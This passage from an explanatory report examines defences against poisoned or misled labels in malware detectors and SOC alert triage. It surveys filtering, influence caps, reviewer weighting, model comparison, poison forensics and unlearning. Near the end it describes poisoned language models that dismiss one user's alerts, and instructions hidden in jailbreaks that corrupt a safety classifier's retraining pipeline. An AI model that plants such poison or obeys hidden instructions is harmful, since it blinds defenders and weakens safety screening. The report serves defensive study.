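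The test failed against spam designed to get one particular future message blocked, such as a competitor's bid. The 50 test emails contained nothing like that message, so the test did not detect the damage. The labels were correct in both attacks, but a wrong label on a new malware family could go unnoticed for the same reason.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) reports a similar failure with an Android malware detector. The attacker added a few features of one malicious app to each of many harmless apps, so that the retrained detector would miss the malicious one. Among 97 successful attacks, reject on negative impact prevented none. A version designed to protect that specific app prevented only 15%, because each altered app had little effect on its own. That version also requires the defender to know the attacker's targets, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks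 with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), which attacked models that predict numbers, reject on negative impact sometimes gave worse results than no defence.

Testing examples in groups makes small effects easier to see and requires less retraining. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues grouped data by source (simulated sensors) and dropped a source if the model did better without it. With 280 trusted examples for testing, this method restored nearly all the accuracy lost to one attack, but with fewer than 120 it was no better than doing nothing.

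These attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and the compromised sensors sent only false data. A misled analyst, however, is still right about most files, so dropping all of that analyst's labels could do more harm than good. A SOC could instead group labels that rest on the same evidence, such as a signing certificate or a colleague's note, but the experiments did not cover this.

The test data must also be free of the attacker's influence. In a small simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, removing one source's false examples from training moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% while that source's examples remained in the test data, so the source looked useful. When the researchers removed its examples from the test data too, accuracy rose to 93%. A SOC that tests new labels against the same analysts' older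 verdicts could likewise mistake harmful labels for useful ones.

### Capping influence

A cap limits how much one label, source or group of similar files can change the model. In the malware detector that Brad Miller's group built, a file that a reviewer labels benign has ten times the weight of an ordinary benign file. If a reviewer wrongly clears ten variants of one program, the variants together have the weight of 100 ordinary benign files. Capping the total weight of each group of similar files at 20 would cut their weight by four fifths.

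*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends limiting the number or weight of very similar files. It did not test such a limit, but it varied the number of poisoned files per target. On average, detectors misjudged 92% of the targets with 100 poisoned files each and 56% with five. A strict cap would therefore make the attack less effective but not stop it, and an attacker could try to make the files different enough to avoid being grouped together.

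Caps also weaken correct labels. When a new malware family appears, analysts may label a dozen similar files in a week, and the next model needs to learn from them. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) describes a related conflict, in which methods meant to improve a model's performance on small groups do not reliably distinguish legitimate examples from poison.

Another cap limits how far a single example can move the model during training. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) calls this promising because poisoned examples tend to move the model more than ordinary ones do. However, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, proved that a closely related limit is usually weak. They studied a simple model that updates after every example, and they restricted the size of each example's features, which also restricts how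 far the example can move the model.

In one analysis, the attacker knows all the data, can insert examples anywhere and wants the model to end up within a distance ε of a chosen target. The number of examples needed grows only with log(λ/ε), where λ is the size of the target model's weights. Getting ten times closer to the target therefore takes a roughly fixed number of extra examples. A tighter limit raises the number needed but also makes the system reject more ordinary data.

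Wang and colleagues also analysed the case where the attacker adds examples but cannot choose their labels. Depending on the task, the attacker may still reach the target model quickly, or may be unable to reach it with any number of examples. Misleading the labeller could let the attacker reach a target model that correct labels would have made unreachable.

The filter Wang and colleagues found most promising, called Slab, rejects examples that lie too far from the centre of their class, measured along the line between the two classes' centres. They set it up with clean data and attacked the model as a whole. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested a related filter against wrong labels on chosen files, and the share of targets misjudged fell only from 92% to 86%. The best of the six defences in that test reduced it to 82%. Five of the six removed the most suspicious 5% of files in each class,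 although less than 4% of the training data was poisoned. According to the paper, the poisoned files looked too much like normal training data for the filters to pick them out.

### Estimating each reviewer's reliability

If several people label the same files, a system can estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with the others, and give reliable people more weight. *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) combines this idea with a test of the model's accuracy on secured data. If a new batch of labels lowers that accuracy too much, three other people relabel the batch. The system discards examples on which their answers conflict. If all three agree on a different label from the original, the system lowers its estimate of the first labeller's reliability.

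One test of the method used photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, with 11 simulated labellers. Labellers made random mistakes 5% of the time, and one malicious labeller called aeroplanes frogs. The method reached 89% accuracy with about a third of the images. A comparison system, which chose images at random and did not check its labellers, stayed near 50% even with all the images. That 50% is surprisingly low, because one labeller in 11 would mislabel only about 9% of the aeroplanes if the work were split equally.

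The test therefore included both random and targeted errors, but the targeted ones came from one person whom the others could contradict. A misleading cue can fool every reviewer but one. Suppose five reviewers label the same 100 files. Each reviewer mislabels five of the 90 ordinary files, and no two mislabel the same one. The other ten files are malware with a forged approval record, which misleads four of the reviewers. The fifth checks the network records and labels all ten correctly.

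A common rule gives a reviewer with accuracy *p* a weight of log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The table uses natural logarithms.

| | Agreement with the majority | True accuracy | Weight based on agreement | Weight based on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four misled reviewers | 95% | 85% | 2.94 | 1.73 |
| The reviewer who checked the network | 85% | 95% | 1.73 | 2.94 |

The system gives the most accurate reviewer the least weight. Even if it weighted reviewers by their true accuracy, the attacker's files would still be mislabeled, because the four misled reviewers would outvote the fifth by 6.9 to 2.9. Those four are reliable on ordinary files but wrong on all the attacker's files, and an average over both doesn't show the difference.

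Lin and colleagues calculated that if three labellers are each right about 94% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of them will almost certainly be right. Separate scores for each kind of evidence, based on cases where the team later learned the truth, would be more useful, but few such cases will exist for a new trick.

### Delaying and rechecking influential labels

A team can discover some wrong labels by waiting. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes an experiment in which 19,632 Android apps were adapted from apps labeled benign in an older dataset and sent to VirusTotal. In 7,785 cases, VirusTotal's products apparently now classified the original app as malicious too, probably because they had begun to detect malware they once missed.

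Waiting also delays the benefit of correct labels, and Brad Miller's group found reviews valuable because they provided labels early. A team could therefore hold back only the labels that would change the model most. It would train the model with and without each group of new labels. If adding a group changed the model's classification of many alerts or files from malicious to benign, a second analyst would check those labels using different evidence.

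*Weaponizing Ground Truth* recommends extra checks, such as running the file in a sandbox, when antivirus products disagree or when a label is close to the cut-off or changes abruptly. The paper did not test this advice. Its attack made all 13 products give the same wrong verdict, so neither disagreement nor closeness to the cut-off would have triggered a check.

### Comparing the old and new models

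Before releasing a retrained model, a team can run it and the old one on the same test files. If the team compares only average accuracy, a small targeted change can look like an improvement. This could happen if, for example, the attacker's malware family made up only 20 of 10,000 test files.

| Test files | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 harmless files | 8,910 | 8,925 |
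| 980 malicious files from other families | 882 | 897 |
| 20 files from the attacker's family | 18 | 0 |
| All 10,000 files | 9,810 (98.10%) | 9,822 (98.22%) |

The new model misses the whole family, but it has also learned from recent correct labels, and those gains outweigh the loss. If misled analysts had also labelled the 20 test files benign, the new model would seem even better, with a measured accuracy of 98.42% compared with 97.94% for the old model.

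A more useful comparison lists the files on which the two models disagree. Here, the list would include 18 files from the same family that the old model caught and the new one misses. Software can group these files by similarity even if nobody has named the family. An analyst should then review them without relying on the evidence that led to the original labels. The comparison will miss the attack if the test set contains no files from the family, or if the old model already missed the ones it does contain.

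The choice of old model matters too. Karlsen and Eilertsen imagined a team that replaces its language model with a version that someone else has fine-tuned and secretly poisoned. The two original models scored about 18% on their invented alerts and the poisoned versions scored 82.7%, so the team would see a large improvement. Versions fine-tuned on clean labels scored 96% and 86%, but a team with only the original and poisoned models would not know this. Breaking the results down by user would have exposed the attack, because the poisoned models always dismissed malicious alerts from the user called Alice and the original models never did.

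Lin and colleagues note that targeted poisoning can leave accuracy on clean data unchanged, but they judged their defence against it by test accuracy, which cannot show whether the attacker's chosen images got through. David Miller and colleagues say falling accuracy is a useful warning of attacks on overall performance if the defender has clean data to compare against. Detection is harder if the attacker influenced the data from the start and nobody can identify a clean part.

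### Withdrawing labels after an attack

After discovering an intrusion, the team needs to find every label the intruder influenced. This is much easier if the system recorded who assigned each label, when, on what evidence, and which models trained on it. If investigators discover that an intruder forged a maintenance approval, for example, they can search for every benign verdict that cites it, correct those labels and retrain. They should also recalculate any statistics based on those verdicts, and recheck labels that analysts accepted on the advice of a corrupted model.

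Without such records, the team has to work backwards from the model's mistake. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that starts with one misclassified input. It groups training examples by their effect on the model, discards the groups that did not contribute to the mistake, and repeats this until only the suspicious examples remain. In tests with six kinds of targeted attack on image and malware classifiers, more than 98.4% of the examples it identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96.8% of all the poisoned examples.

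The tool needs the full training data and a confirmed mistake, so it helps only after an attack has succeeded and someone has noticed. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction, but these identified less than 69% of the poison in one test. *Delta-Influence* (2024) later adapted influence functions to trace several kinds of poisoning, sometimes from a single affected example, and outperformed five other detection methods. Neither project used labels from misled analysts.

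Removing the wrong labels found so far and retraining may not repair the model. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), researchers manipulated 1% of the training data. When they removed 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained, the rest still caused harm. *Potion* (2024) explains that the new model learns the planted behaviour again from the undiscovered examples. If an attacker obtained 50 wrong labels and the team found 40, ten would remain, and in some of the Android experiments by Lan's group, five doctored apps were enough for the attack to work.

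Some methods try to repair the trained model instead. Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a hidden trigger when researchers had identified only 10% of the manipulated examples, but it also significantly reduced overall accuracy. It failed completely when the manipulation confused two classes, which is closer to mislabelling malware as benign. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing repair methods deteriorate quickly when the defender has found less than 80% of the manipulated data. Stored links from labels to the forged evidence could help a team find more of the wrong labels than a search for unusual files would, but the team would miss verdicts that the forgery influenced if the analyst's notes didn't mention it.

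### What a robustly reliable learner guarantees

Most defences offer no proof that a particular prediction is right. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, designed a learner that gives each prediction with a number, η. The prediction is guaranteed to be correct if two conditions hold:

- The true rule for separating the two classes is one of the rules that the learner considers.
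- The attacker has corrupted at most a fraction η of the training examples.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker aimed every corrupted example at that one prediction. Earlier guarantees typically showed only that a limited attack could not have changed a prediction, which is of little use if the prediction was already wrong.

If all the original labels follow the true rule and an attacker corrupts at most 2% of the examples, the true rule disagrees with at most 2% of the data that the learner receives. The true rule is therefore one of the rules with an error rate of 2% or less on that data. The learner can consider all of these rules, and if they all give a file the same label, that label is guaranteed to be correct.

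Suppose a detector uses one score from 0 to 100, and every file above some true threshold is malicious. The training data contain 1,000 files spread evenly over the scores, and their labels perfectly fit a threshold of 60. If an attacker could have corrupted up to 20 labels, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 58 to 62, because moving it by two points puts 20 files on the wrong side. Files below 58 are certainly benign and files above 62 are certainly malicious, but the learner can't guarantee a correct answer for files between those scores. If the attacker could have corrupted up to 100 labels, the uncertain range would stretch from about 50 to 70.

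Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can do better in the region where the low-error rules disagree. An attacker who can't force a confident mistake may still be able to prevent the learner from giving a guarantee on a chosen file. Someone in the SOC would then have to judge that file by other means.

The guarantee also requires the team to set an upper bound on the share of wrong labels, but nobody can count the labels an attacker caused when the analysts do not know they were misled. Ordinary mistakes count toward this bound too, so if analysts mislabel 10% of files, a guarantee for 2% corruption does not apply, even without an attacker. Real malware also may not follow any rule the detector can represent. In that case, a weaker guarantee holds, which allows a confident mistake only if every low-error rule would make it too.

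Balcan and colleagues' proofs also cover active learning, where an attacker can concentrate on the examples that people label. In a week with 8,400 new files and 560 reviews, mislabeling 1% of all the files would mean 84 wrong labels. If all 84 were among the reviewed files, 15% of the reviews would be wrong. The proofs cover both random and targeted errors, provided the total stays within the bound, but they don't show that analysts' errors in a SOC would stay within it.

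### Replacing the analyst

A team could avoid human bias and fatigue by letting software assign the labels, and software can check every log for every alert. However, attackers can mislead automated labellers too, or corrupt the models they use.

Karlsen and Eilertsen's poisoned models missed all of Alice's alerts, which shows how badly an automated triage system can fail. But both models were small and the alerts all had the same simple structure, so the experiment does not show how easily an attacker could cause the same failure in a live SOC. A team with no analysts would have fewer chances to notice it.

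*Rapid Poison*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports an attack on a pipeline that automatically retrains a classifier to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety rules. When new jailbreaks appear, software generates similar examples and adds them to the training data. By hiding instructions in the jailbreaks, the researchers got the software to generate poisoned examples. They could then make the retrained classifier block harmless requests or miss jailbreaks that the defender had specifically trained it to catch. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to change nearly all the targeted decisions, even though the attackers could not alter harmless examples or any labels.

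The pipeline in that study screens prompts rather than security alerts, but it has the same weakness as an automated triage system that reads an intruder's text and produces training data from it. An attacker would have to guess which false explanation would mislead a human analyst, but can often practise on automated labellers first, as *Weaponizing Ground Truth* did with antivirus products.

People's mistakes also vary more than a model's, as the disagreements among the forensic examiners in Sunde and Dror's study suggest, so one trick is less likely to work every time. Identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistake on the same file, so checking one copy's verdict against the others adds little.

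None of these studies exposed analysts and automated labellers to the same attack, so they do not show which is easier to mislead. A team with both could have the software label each case using records the analyst has not seen, and exclude the case from training if the two labels disagree. This would catch many dismissals by tired or hurried analysts, but not a forgery that appears in both sets of records.
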